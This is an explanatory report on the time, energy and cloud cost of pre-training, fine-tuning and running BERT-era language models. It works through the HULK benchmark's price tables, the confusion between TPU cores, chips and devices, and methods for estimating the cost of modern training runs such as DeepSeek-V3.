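# Measuring the time and cloud cost of pre-trained language models: pre-training, fine-tuning and inference

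## Three phases, and what HULK set out to measure

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that its makers train once on a large body of general text, so that other people can adapt it to particular tasks with far less work. The method became standard in natural language processing after 2018. HULK, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) published in 2020 and 2021, was an early attempt to measure separately how much time and money it takes to build, adapt and run such a model. The makers build a model once, while a popular application may run it millions of times, so whether building accounts for most of the total expense depends on who is paying and for what.

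### From raw text to a working classifier

BERT-Base, the smaller version of the BERT model that Google released in 2018, has 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Suppose someone wants to use it to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones.

Pre-training needs only unlabeled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and picks 15% of them at random for the model to guess, such as "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". It replaces each picked token with a blank marker 80% of the time and with a random one, such as "apple", 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. The model predicts the original from the words on both sides, and after each batch of guesses the training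 program adjusts the parameters to make the right answers more probable. In a second exercise, the model gets two passages and predicts whether they were next to each other in the source.

Devlin and colleagues ran a million such steps, about forty passes over the corpus. The network relates every token to every other, so the work grows with the square of the passage length. To save time, they limited passages to 128 tokens for 90% of the steps and to 512 for the rest. Pre-training BERT-Base took four days on four Cloud TPUs, which are accelerator units that Google rents out, with four chips each.

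The resulting model can fill in blanks, but it needs fine-tuning to sort reviews. The user supplies labelled examples, here the 67,349 training sentences of the film-review dataset SST-2, and adds one small layer that turns the model's 768-number summary of a sentence into a score for each label. With two labels, this layer adds 1,536 weights to the model's 110 million, and training adjusts all of them together. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the examples in batches of 32, or about 6,300 steps, and tried four step sizes to find the best. BERT-Base classified 93.5% of the test sentences correctly. Anyone starting from the pre-trained model could replicate any result in their paper in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

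Inference is the use of the finished classifier. A new review passes through the layers once to produce two probabilities, and no parameters change. Each pass takes milliseconds, but inference continues for as long as the application is in use. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had passed 100 million inferences by early 2020.

Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, put all three phases on one machine with four GPUs (graphics processors, the other common accelerator) and measured the electricity. Pre-training BERT-Base took 368 kilowatt-hours. Fine-tuning it on SST-2, with one GPU, took 0.081, and classifying a thousand sentences one at a time took about 0.0007. One pre-training run therefore used as much energy as some 4,500 fine-tuning runs, and one fine-tuning run as much as about 117,000 inferences. (Their table prints 12,000 for the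 last ratio, which does not fit their own energy figures.)

### The models under comparison

HULK covers BERT and five families that followed it. BERT also comes in a larger size, BERT-Large, with about 340 million parameters. XLNet resembles BERT-Large in architecture, but its training task takes more computation and it uses about ten times more data. RoBERTa is BERT trained differently, on 160 gigabytes of text for around 25,000 GPU-hours and without the passage-matching task. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer, which shrinks its "large" version to 18 million parameters. DistilBERT is a small model that learns to imitate a finished BERT. Wang and colleagues found that this imitation stage added about half as much energy as the original pre-training used, but then nearly halved the energy of each fine-tuning run. ELECTRA, a 2020 addition, comes in sizes of 14 and 110 million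 parameters, and its developers pre-trained the small one on a single GPU in four days.

### From hours to dollars

One multiplication turns any of these training runs into a price:

cloud cost = number of devices × hours × price per device-hour

Pre-training BERT-Base on four Cloud TPUs for 96 hours, at $4.50 per device per hour, comes to $1,728, the amount in HULK's table of pre-training costs. The total depends on what counts as a device. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) gives an upper estimate of $6,912 for the same run, which is exactly the result of counting sixteen chips and charging each the hourly price of a four-chip unit.

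The number of hours also depends on which training runs it includes. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own projects, a program for analysing sentence structure. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours and would have cost $52 to $175 in the cloud. The whole project, with 4,789 training jobs over six months, took 239,942 GPU-hours and would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. Both totals follow correctly from the formula, but the second is about 2,000 times the first because it includes all the work that led to the final run.

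### Time, money, energy and the alternatives

Hours and dollars are only two possible measures of efficiency. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) reviewed the options, looking for one that stays stable across laboratories, dates and hardware.

One would like to reduce carbon emissions, but they depend on the local power supply. Wang and colleagues had one server in Pittsburgh and another in Haverford, at the other end of Pennsylvania. The official conversion factors were 1,046 and 673 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, respectively, so the same electricity use counts as 55% more carbon in Pittsburgh. Electricity use doesn't depend on the local power supply, but both it and elapsed time vary with the chip. Elapsed time also varies with whatever else the machine is doing.

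Parameter count is independent of hardware, but it is a poor guide to the work a model does. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *ALBERT* that their largest model goes through training data about three times more slowly than BERT-Large on the same number of TPUs, although it has only about 70% as many parameters. Schwartz and colleagues chose to count floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a result requires, which one can calculate from the model's design. They conceded that this count leaves out memory, and that two implementations of one model can do very different amounts of work.

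*HULK* (2020) was meant as a practical reference for people choosing a model for a real application, especially outside universities. Zhou, Chen and colleagues rejected carbon and electricity as "either hard to track or hardware-dependent", parameter count because it does not reflect actual cost, and floating-point operations because they do not convert directly into a bill. They based their budgets on rented cloud machines, which are open to anyone and fairly uniform in configuration and performance.

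Part of this reasoning is weak, because time depends on hardware just as electricity does. HULK controls for hardware by running its tests on one type of GPU, which would have worked for electricity too. The difficulty of tracking energy is the better argument. Strubell and colleagues could give dollar figures for training on TPUs but no energy figures, because there was no public information on the chips' power draw. *Towards Accurate and Reliable Energy Measurement of NLP Models* (2020) compared software energy readings with those from a hardware power meter and found the software inaccurate. Wang and colleagues later calibrated their software against a physical meter, which added 5.9% to its readings, but this method requires physical access to the machine.

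HULK has "energy efficiency benchmark" in its title but contains no energy readings. Wang and colleagues describe its time and cost figures as proxies, and *Efficiency Pentathlon* (2023), a later benchmark that measures inference energy on its own machine, makes the same distinction. Zhou and colleagues defend the proxy by arguing that environmental impact in the cloud correlates strongly with financial cost. That must be roughly true for longer and shorter jobs on the same machine at the same price, but it fails when prices differ. Strubell and colleagues estimate that pre-training BERT-Base on 64 GPUs takes 1,507 kilowatt-hours, including cooling. The price for that same amount of energy use ranges from $3,751 to $12,571, depending on whether the customer accepts interruptions. Electricity is also a small part of the rent, and they put it at $9,870 for their six-month project.

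Time, money and energy can even rank the same two runs differently. Wang and colleagues estimated a million steps of BERT-Base pre-training on short passages in two set-ups:

| Set-up | Elapsed time | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs | 270 hours | 1,080 | 270.9 kWh |
| One GPU | 673 hours | 673 | 419.6 kWh |

At a fixed price per GPU-hour, the single GPU is 38% cheaper but uses 55% more energy, probably because the rest of the machine draws power throughout the longer run. The single-GPU row is extrapolated from a 12-hour trial, so the percentages are approximate, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be an artefact. HULK's numbers are therefore best read only as times and prices. Other projects now measure energy directly, including *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a suite for inference, and Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a leaderboard with new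 ratings about every six months.

### How HULK came about

The word "energy" in HULK's title goes back to alarm in 2019 over a table of carbon estimates published by Strubell and colleagues. The entry that drew attention far outside the field was 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel. That estimate is for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a translation model. The search ran for 979 million training steps, enough to train the basic model more than 3,000 times. The same table lists one pre-training run of BERT-Base on GPUs at 1,438 pounds, somewhat less than one passenger's share of the emissions from air travel between New York and San Francisco.

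In July, Schwartz and colleagues reported on a sample of 60 papers from leading conferences. Of those from ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, 90% aimed at accuracy and 10% at a new efficiency result. They asked researchers to report efficiency alongside accuracy, and used the term "Green AI" for work that does not increase the amount of computation needed. Most later work still cites their definition, according to a review also called *Green AI* (2025).

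In September 2019 UC Santa Barbara's Institute for Energy Efficiency gave two computer scientists, Xifeng Yan and William Wang, $50,000 to make machine learning less wasteful. The university's announcement of the grant, *Making AI More Energy Efficient* (2019), opens with the 626,000 pounds and attributes them to "training a single AI". The institute went further on its own website and attributed them to "a single typical AI/ML model", which overstates the BERT-Base figure by a factor of more than 400. The grant led to HULK, which Wang, his student Xiyou Zhou and two co-authors released as a preprint in February 2020. *HULK* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) appeared in its final version that April as a demonstration paper at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference, with ELECTRA added and the results otherwise almost unchanged.

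### Tasks, clock and leaderboard

HULK tests every model on three established datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Development examples | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | Mark the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in Reuters news | 14,041 | 3,250 | F1 of 91 |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,702 | 19,647 | 85% accuracy |
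| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,349 | 872 | 90% accuracy |

F1 combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names the model finds. The development examples are a separate set for checking progress, and the cut-off is the score a model must reach on them before its time counts. Zhou and colleagues wanted cut-offs high enough that any model passing them would be competent, and low enough that most models would pass. For MNLI, the cut-off of 85% was just above the 84.4% that Devlin and colleagues had reported for BERT-Base on one half of the development set. BERT-Base never reached 85% in HULK's own fine-tuning tests, so HULK recorded no time for it.

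HULK measures time differently in each phase. For fine-tuning, it measures how long the model takes to first reach the cut-off, a rule taken from an earlier contest, DAWNBench. For inference, it averages the time per example over a thousand examples. For pre-training, under HULK's rules, the tester saves a copy of the model every thousand steps and fine-tunes it, and timing stops once a copy passes the cut-offs. Zhou and colleagues did not do this for their own baselines, but took the hardware and training times from the original papers. HULK's published pre-training figures are therefore for complete runs rather than the time needed to reach the cut-offs.

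To combine tasks that take very different amounts of time, HULK scores each model by dividing BERT-Large's time on each task by that model's time and adding the three ratios. BERT-Large therefore scores 3, and a model twice as fast on every task scores 6. The same calculation with dollars instead of time ranks models by cost.

Anyone could enter through CodaLab, a website that hosts research competitions. Under HULK's instructions, entrants submit a file with their name and affiliation, a one-page description of the method with a link to open code, and a table of results. The table gives one timing and three scores for pre-training, three timings and three scores for fine-tuning, and three timings for inference. The papers also require training logs, the number of parameters and, for cloud machines, the cost. Entrants do not have to report energy use.

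HULK has no known outside submissions. The leaderboard picture in the 2020 preprint has two entries, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, which are Zhou and colleagues' own baselines from November 2019. (The picture's heading gives the target as an F1 of 90 on test data, but the paper's rule is 91 on development data.) In July 2025 the website's place for a sample submission still read "To appear here". An outside entry may have been posted and later removed, but every published HULK result is from Zhou and colleagues.

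A rival contest did better that year. Wang and Wolf (2020), in *Overview of the SustaiNLP 2020 Shared Task*, report six submissions, which cut energy use by up to twentyfold compared with a standard BERT while losing less than a point of performance. The contest measured only the energy used at inference. The organisers left out training because nearly every entrant would start from an existing pre-trained model, and they saw no obvious way to account for the energy already used to train it.

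## Pre-training costs worked out from papers and price lists

The pre-training costs that Zhou and colleagues published are estimates, as HULK's website states. The team multiplied the hardware and hours reported in the original papers by cloud prices at the time. Anyone can repeat the calculation without a GPU, but the result is accurate only if the number of devices, the hours and the price are all right. Published estimates have got each of these wrong, sometimes by a factor of five or more.

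### HULK's table, row by row

For RoBERTa, HULK lists 1,024 V100s (a GPU made by Nvidia) for one day. That is 24,576 GPU-hours, and at $3.06 each they cost $75,203. For ALBERT-xxlarge, the biggest ALBERT, it lists 1,024 TPU v3 chips for 32 hours. Google rented out these chips in devices of four, at $8 per device-hour, so the price is 256 × 32 × $8 = $65,536. The other rows work the same way, and every price that HULK prints comes out to the dollar:

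| Model | Hardware and time | Device-hours | Price per device-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 4 TPU v2 devices, 96 hours | 384 | $4.50 | $1,728 |
| BERT-Large | 16 TPU v2 devices, 96 hours | 1,536 | $4.50 | $6,912 |
| XLNet-Large | 128 TPU v3 devices, 60 hours | 7,680 | $8.00 | $61,440 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,024 V100s, 24 hours | 24,576 | $3.06 | $75,203 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 1,024 V100s, 24 hours | 24,576 | $3.06 | $75,203 |
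| ALBERT-xxlarge | 256 TPU v3 devices, 32 hours | 8,192 | $8.00 | $65,536 |
| DistilBERT | 8 V100s, 90 hours | 720 | $3.06 | $2,203 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 1 V100, 96 hours | 96 | $3.06 | $294 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 4 TPU v3 devices, 96 hours | 384 | $8.00 | $3,072 |

HULK's table also lists XLNet-Base and ALBERT-Base, but without prices. The only ALBERT model with a pre-training price is not in HULK's fine-tuning and inference tests, which use the base and large sizes. DistilBERT's $2,203 covers only the stage in which it learns to imitate a finished BERT-Base. Pre-training that BERT-Base as well would bring the total to $3,931.

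The caption gives prices for the TPU v3 and the V100 but not for the TPU v2, which trained both BERT models. Dividing BERT-Large's $6,912 by its 1,536 device-hours gives $4.50 per device-hour, which was the standard price of a v2 device on Google Cloud's list in July 2020. Using the caption's $8 price for the TPU v3 instead would give $12,288 for BERT-Large.

HULK also describes BERT's hardware as 4 and 16 "TPU v2 Pods", which should read Cloud TPU devices. A Pod is a supercomputer that can hold more than 1,000 chips, and a single v3 Pod can train BERT in 76 minutes, according to Stone in *Google's scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods*. The mistake probably comes from Devlin and colleagues' statement that they trained BERT-Base on four Cloud TPUs "in Pod configuration", with 16 chips in all. TechTarget put the top price for a v2 Pod at a little under $400 an hour,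 so four days on sixteen of them would have cost around $600,000. Despite the wrong label, HULK's price for BERT-Large is correct for sixteen devices.

### Core, chip or device

Each TPU chip of that generation has two cores, so a four-chip device has eight. Google's list gave a price per device, while papers reported their hardware in different units. Preemptible devices are cheaper because Google can take them back at any time. The TPU v3 prices work out as follows.

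| Unit | Cores | Standard price per hour | Preemptible price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Chip | 2 | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| Device | 8 | $8.00 | $2.40 |

In June 2019 the entrepreneur Elliot Turner wrote on Twitter that XLNet cost $245,000 to train. The first version of the XLNet paper reported using 512 TPU v3 chips for 2.5 days, and he had charged $8 an hour for each chip (512 × 60 × $8 = $245,760). *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models*, an article on the AI news site Synced, pointed out that $8 an hour is the price of a device with four chips, so the 512 chips fill 128 devices and cost $61,440. James Bradbury, a researcher at Google, made the same correction but added that the XLNet team might have meant 512 cores, which would fill only 64 devices and cost $30,720. HULK uses the $61,440 figure and cites Synced for it. This figure is the best reading,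 because the final version of the XLNet paper still says "chips".

The same check on GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, gives a different result. Strubell and colleagues list it at 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, with an upper price of $43,008. That is 32 × 168 × $8, which again charges the price of a device for each chip. Thirty-two chips would fill eight devices and cost $10,752. But the price is probably right, and the listing should have said "devices" instead of "chips". Synced cites a report in The Register that OpenAI used 256 cores at $256 an hour. That is 32 devices, which would cost exactly $43,008 for a week.

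Others had made the opposite mistake of charging the device price for every core. When sharemywin asked on the forum Hacker News what it would cost to replicate GPT-2 (*Ask HN*), a reply quoted an estimate of $2,048 an hour that contained this error, and then the correction to 32 devices. The evidence for the week of training is weaker than the evidence for the hardware. Strubell and colleagues took the duration from an exchange on Reddit, and according to Synced, OpenAI had not specified it.

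Willison (2026) quotes a note by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that repeats the wrong unit, giving 32 TPU v3 chips and a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy compares this with the $73 it now costs him to train a model that scores higher, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The 600-fold figure holds if OpenAI used 32 devices, but with 32 chips the fall would be about 150-fold.

Strubell and colleagues' well-known estimate for architecture search also mixes units. They calculate that the search would take about 32,600 hours on one TPU v2 core, but they apply the hourly price of a whole eight-core device, which gives $146,848. If the search kept all eight cores of each device busy, it would cost about $18,400. They estimate that the same search on GPUs would cost $3.2 million. Much of the difference between their two estimates arises because they calculate the GPU hours as if every step took as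 long as a step of the big version of the translation model, but use the base version's speed for the TPU hours. Their estimate of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide is based on the same GPU hours.

A price per core avoids some of this confusion. Training Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes and detects fake news, reportedly took two weeks and cost $25,000 at $0.30 per core-hour. That implies roughly 250 cores, about as many as GPT-2 used. Grover's training took twice as long as GPT-2's but cost 42% less, because $0.30 per core is the preemptible rate. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* now lists TPUs by the chip, for example at $2.10 an hour for a TPU v5p. In 2019, one had to divide the number of chips by four to estimate the cost, but doing so now would make the estimate four times too low.

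### Which training run the price covers

HULK's prices for XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the three most expensive families in its table, are for shorter training runs than those that produced the best results in the final papers.

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) reports in its final version that training took about 5.5 days on 512 chips. At HULK's rate, this costs 128 × 132 × $8 = $135,168, or 2.2 times HULK's figure. The number of steps is 500,000 in both versions, but the batch grew from 2,048 passages to 8,192. If both descriptions are accurate, the final run processed four times as much text in 2.2 times the time, or about 80% more text per dollar on the same rented chips. Accuracy on MNLI, the entailment task in HULK, rose from 89.8% to 90.8%.

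For RoBERTa, the usual figure of about 25,000 GPU-hours covers only 100,000 training steps. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) report in *RoBERTa* that these steps took about a day on 1,024 GPUs. They then trained for 300,000 and 500,000 steps, and used the 500,000-step model for their main results. HULK states in its caption that its price is for 100,000 steps. At the same speed, 500,000 steps take five days and cost $376,013.

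HULK lists the same $75,203 for RoBERTa-Base as for RoBERTa-Large, although the one-day run on 1,024 GPUs behind that figure trained the large model. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT-Base on a quarter as many devices as BERT-Large over the same four days, and Lan and colleagues found that BERT-Base trained 4.7 times faster than BERT-Large. At those ratios, 500,000 steps of RoBERTa-Base would cost between $80,000 and $94,000. HULK's figure is close to this range only by coincidence, because it is based on too large a model and too few steps.

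The 32 hours for ALBERT-xxlarge come from an experiment in which Lan and colleagues trained it and BERT-Large for about the same time. ALBERT-xxlarge completed 125,000 steps. Their best single models trained for 1 million and 1.5 million steps, or 8 and 12 times as long. Lan and colleagues report in the final paper that they used between 64 and 512 TPUs, depending on the size of the model, so HULK's figure of 1,024 may come from an earlier version. If ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest model, used 512 TPUs, the 32-hour run cost $32,768, and the two longer runs cost $262,144 and $393,216.

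Counts of floating-point operations offer a check that does not depend on prices. *ELECTRA* (2020) gives such counts for most of these models. The table below compares them with the recalculated prices, taking BERT-Large as 1:

| Model | HULK's price | Price of the longer run | Price relative to BERT-Large | Operations relative to BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | $6,912 | – | 1 | 1 |
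| XLNet-Large | $61,440 | $135,168 | 20 | 21 |
| RoBERTa-Large | $75,203 | $376,013 | 54 | 17 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | $65,536 | $262,144 to $393,216 | 38 to 57 | 163 |

XLNet's cost matches the amount of computation it needed almost perfectly. RoBERTa looks about three times too expensive for its computation. It was trained on V100 GPUs, which each cost 50% more per hour than a TPU v3 chip and probably also ran further below their peak speed.

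The estimated price of pre-training ALBERT looks too low, possibly because Lan and colleagues counted devices when they wrote "TPUs". If so, the million-step run would cost $1,048,576, about 152 times the price of BERT-Large, which is close to the ratio of their operation counts. Their paper is unclear on this point, so the price is uncertain by at least a factor of four.

This check contradicts HULK's ranking of the three models. HULK's table lists RoBERTa as the most expensive, followed by ALBERT and XLNet, but ALBERT required by far the most operations, followed by XLNet and then RoBERTa. The check does support HULK's orders of magnitude. A single pre-training run of either BERT model cost thousands of dollars at list prices, and pre-training its larger successors to their best published results cost $100,000 or more.

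Smaller differences in the table mean very little. When the ELECTRA team trained both ELECTRA-Base and BERT-Base, each took four days on 16 TPU v3s and the same number of operations. HULK lists ELECTRA-Base at $3,072, 78% more than BERT-Base at $1,728, because it priced BERT-Base on the older, cheaper chips that Devlin and colleagues had used. *ELECTRA* warns readers to take its training times "with a grain of salt", because the hardware differed and some of the code was not optimised.

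### List prices and actual bills

The price of a device-hour depends on the date and the terms. AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018) gives a launch price of $6.50 an hour. At that price, pre-training BERT-Large, which took 1,536 device-hours, would have cost $9,984. Four months later, Google Cloud (2018) introduced preemptible TPUs at 70% off. At the later preemptible price of $1.35 an hour, the same run would have cost $2,074 if interruptions wasted no work. Google suggested that researchers on a tight budget pre-train BERT-Base on a single preemptible device for about two weeks, and Synced puts the cost of this at about $500.

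GPU prices also varied. HULK uses a price of $3.06 an hour for a V100, while Strubell and colleagues list $2.48 for standard use and $0.74 for preemptible use. Pre-training RoBERTa for 500,000 steps takes 122,880 GPU-hours, so it would cost $376,013, $304,742 or $90,931 at these prices.

HULK's rate was not really available for the largest runs. A model that trains on 128 devices needs fast connections between them, and according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, devices rented individually had no direct network connection to one another. Customers who needed that connection had to rent part of a Pod, which required either a trial quota or a commitment of one or three years. Data Center Knowledge's *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* reports a price of $32 an hour for a slice with 32 v3 cores, which is the same $8 per device. For anything larger, customers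 had to ask a sales representative. A one-year commitment to the 32-core slice cost $176,601 after a 37% discount, which is more than the recalculated price of XLNet's final run, even though the slice had only one thirty-second as many chips as that run used.

Connected v2 devices cost more than the same number of separate ones. TechTarget gives a price of $24 an hour for a 16-chip slice, while four separate devices cost $18 an hour. Because Devlin and colleagues trained BERT-Base on 16 connected chips, an outsider copying their set-up would have paid $2,304 rather than $1,728.

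Some of the people who trained these models probably paid far less than the list price. BERT came from Google, as did much of the work on XLNet, and Synced thought it unlikely that Google's cloud division would charge the company's own researchers in full. Outsiders could also get free machines. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes a reproduction of GPT-2 on TPUs from a Google programme for researchers. These included, at one point, a preemptible machine with 512 v3 cores, which would have cost about $154 an hour at the preemptible device rate.

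Strubell and colleagues calculated that the GPUs for their six-month project would cost $145,000 to buy, plus electricity. Renting them at standard prices would have cost more than twice as much, and purchased GPUs could be reused for the next project.

### Repeated runs and tuning

Each of HULK's prices covers one successful run, but a laboratory also pays for its other runs. Before the main RoBERTa run, Liu and colleagues pre-trained a series of base-sized models to compare ways of hiding words, input formats and batch sizes. Their paper does not give the training hours for any of these models, so outsiders cannot add their cost to the price.

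AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, tried to allow for such work in *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020). Its figures are rough list prices, drawn from the company's own data, for training BERT models of three sizes:

| Parameters | One run | With tuning and repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

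AI21's price for one run is about 45% higher than HULK's for the two sizes that both cover. This is reasonable agreement for such estimates, and it supports HULK's figures for BERT better than those for the later models. The right-hand column is always 20 times the middle one because AI21 assumed two configurations with ten runs each. AI21 called this a "somewhat modest upper bound", so the factor of 20 is a judgement about typical practice rather than a count of actual runs.

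Strubell and colleagues calculated the cost of their whole project, which was about 2,000 times the cost of one run. The shortest job lasted three minutes and ended in a crash, and the longest took nine days. They estimate that just adapting the finished model to a new dataset takes 24 training jobs and costs $1,238 to $4,205 in total.

That factof of 2,000 should not be applied to BERT or anything larger, because it comes from a program so cheap to run that its developers could afford thousands of runs. AI21 notes that developers can save a great deal by doing most of their experiments on small models first. For T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, AI21 puts a single run well above $1.3 million and the whole project at perhaps $10 million, assuming two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of small ones. By these estimates, the project cost up to about eight times as much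 as a single run. Three cases, two of them based on guesses, cannot establish a rule, but it makes sense that the multiple shrinks as the final run gets more expensive.

Cost also depends on a researcher's budget and patience. Yoav Shoham, AI21's co-chief executive, said in Synced's *AI21 Labs Asks* that the same task could cost $100,000 or $1 million, depending partly on whether the researcher is willing to wait three weeks for a thorough analysis.

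Only the model's developer pays for pre-training. For a company that downloads the finished weights of BERT or RoBERTa, expenses start with fine-tuning. HULK's prices understate what pre-training costs the developer, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

### What a given score costs

HULK aims to compare the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, but the price of a complete run can be a poor measure of that. RoBERTa-Large scored 89.0% on MNLI after 100,000 steps on roughly the same text as BERT. HULK's cut-off is 85%, so the model probably passed it well before the end of the $75,203 run, and HULK's own rules for pre-training would have stopped the timing at that point.

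Later training steps improve accuracy less and less. With the larger collection of text, RoBERTa-Large reached 89.3% after 100,000 steps, 90.0% after 300,000 and 90.2% after 500,000. The last 200,000 steps added 0.2 percentage points and would cost $150,405 at HULK's rate. BERT-Base shows the same pattern on a smaller budget. Devlin and colleagues found that the second half of its million steps added almost one point on MNLI. At list prices, that half accounts for more than half of the $1,728, because the longest passages came at the end.

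The best illustration is ELECTRA-Small, because its developers published scores for several shorter training times. The scores are averages on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI and SST-2. The prices below use HULK's $3.06 for a V100:

| Model | Time on one V100 | Cost | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Small | 6 hours | $18 | 74.1 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 12 hours | $37 | 76.0 |
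| ELECTRA-Small | 1 day | $73 | 77.7 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 2 days | $147 | 79.0 |
| ELECTRA-Small | 4 days | $294 | 79.9 |
| BERT-Small | 4 days | $294 | 75.1 |

The ELECTRA team trained BERT-Small, a model the same size as ELECTRA-Small, for comparison. Each full run cost $294, but ELECTRA-Small passed BERT-Small's final score within 12 hours, at a cost of $37.

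## Estimating the cost of today's large training runs

HULK's pre-training prices start from the hardware and hours that each model's developers had published. The developers of the largest models now often publish neither. OpenAI, for instance, has not disclosed how many chips it used to train GPT-4, or for how long. An outsider can still estimate the hours from the amount of arithmetic in the training run:

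cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one GPU actually completes in an hour. Dividing the total number of operations by it gives GPU-hours, and the rest is the same multiplication as for BERT.

### Where the terms come from

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Two compute the model's prediction, and four work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. This estimate leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a passage to one another, which make up a larger share of the total as passages get longer.

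Anyone who can download a model can count its parameters, but many developers keep the number of training tokens secret. It is no longer safe to estimate that number with the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to be about the best use of a fixed amount of computation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 15 trillion training tokens for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. That is about 214 tokens per parameter, so the old rule would have put the training cost at less than a tenth of the correct amount.

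Peak speed comes from the chip maker's data sheet. Nvidia rates its H100 GPU at 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and at twice that for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Its data sheets often list double these figures, but the doubled figures apply only when half of the numbers in certain tables are zero, which is rare in training.

GPUs in large jobs never reach their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of that peak they reach. Some developers report it. Otherwise, the estimator has to use a value from similar jobs, usually between 30% and 50%. The price per GPU-hour comes from a price list, a market index or a contract, and is the least certain term in the estimate.

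### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 to test the formula. The model has 671 billion parameters in many separate blocks, but it sends each token through only a few of them, with 37 billion parameters in all. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips:

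| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek describes the 2,048 GPUs as "our cluster", so it may never have paid an hourly rent for them. At $1.50 per GPU-hour the total would be $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be $8.4 million.

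Only the 37 billion active parameters are used for each token, so pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Over 2,664,000 GPU-hours, that is 343 trillion operations per second for each GPU. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, so the implied utilisation is 35%. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak is 17%. The formula works with either percentage, as long as it is paired with the peak used to calculate it. Combining the 8-bit peak with 35% utilisation would give 1.3 million hours and $2.6 million, half the correct result.

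Without the published hours, an outsider might have assumed a 16-bit utilisation of 30% to 50%. The formula then gives 1.8 to 3.1 million GPU-hours, a range that includes the true number. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the cost is between $2.8 million and $9.2 million. Price accounts for more of this spread than utilisation does.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reports a similar test, with a prediction of 2.5 million GPU-hours and a cost of $2.9 million. The predicted hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's total, but the predicted cost is too low by almost half because the calculation implies a price of only $1.16 per GPU-hour.

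DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is the price of V3's final training run at an assumed rental rate. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The table also has no line for salaries, or for training the separate R1-series reasoning model whose skills V3 learned during post-training. DeepSeek must have spent more than $5.6 million to develop V3.

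The 5,000 hours of post-training are also low by later standards. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 258,048 H800-hours, about 50 times as many, for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1. The listed price of $0.53 million again works out at about $2 per GPU-hour.

### Checking published hours

The formula can also be solved for utilisation to check its inputs. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a higher result means that one of the inputs is wrong. For example, using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would imply that each GPU ran at six times its 16-bit peak.

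The same check works on other entries in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Two of them are SEA-LION models, which are existing American models with further training for the languages of Southeast Asia. All the GPUs here have the same 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second:

| Model | Parameters in use | Tokens | GPU-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,664,000 | 35% |
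| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6,000,000 | 29% |
| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | 70 billion | 200 billion | 76,160 | 31% |
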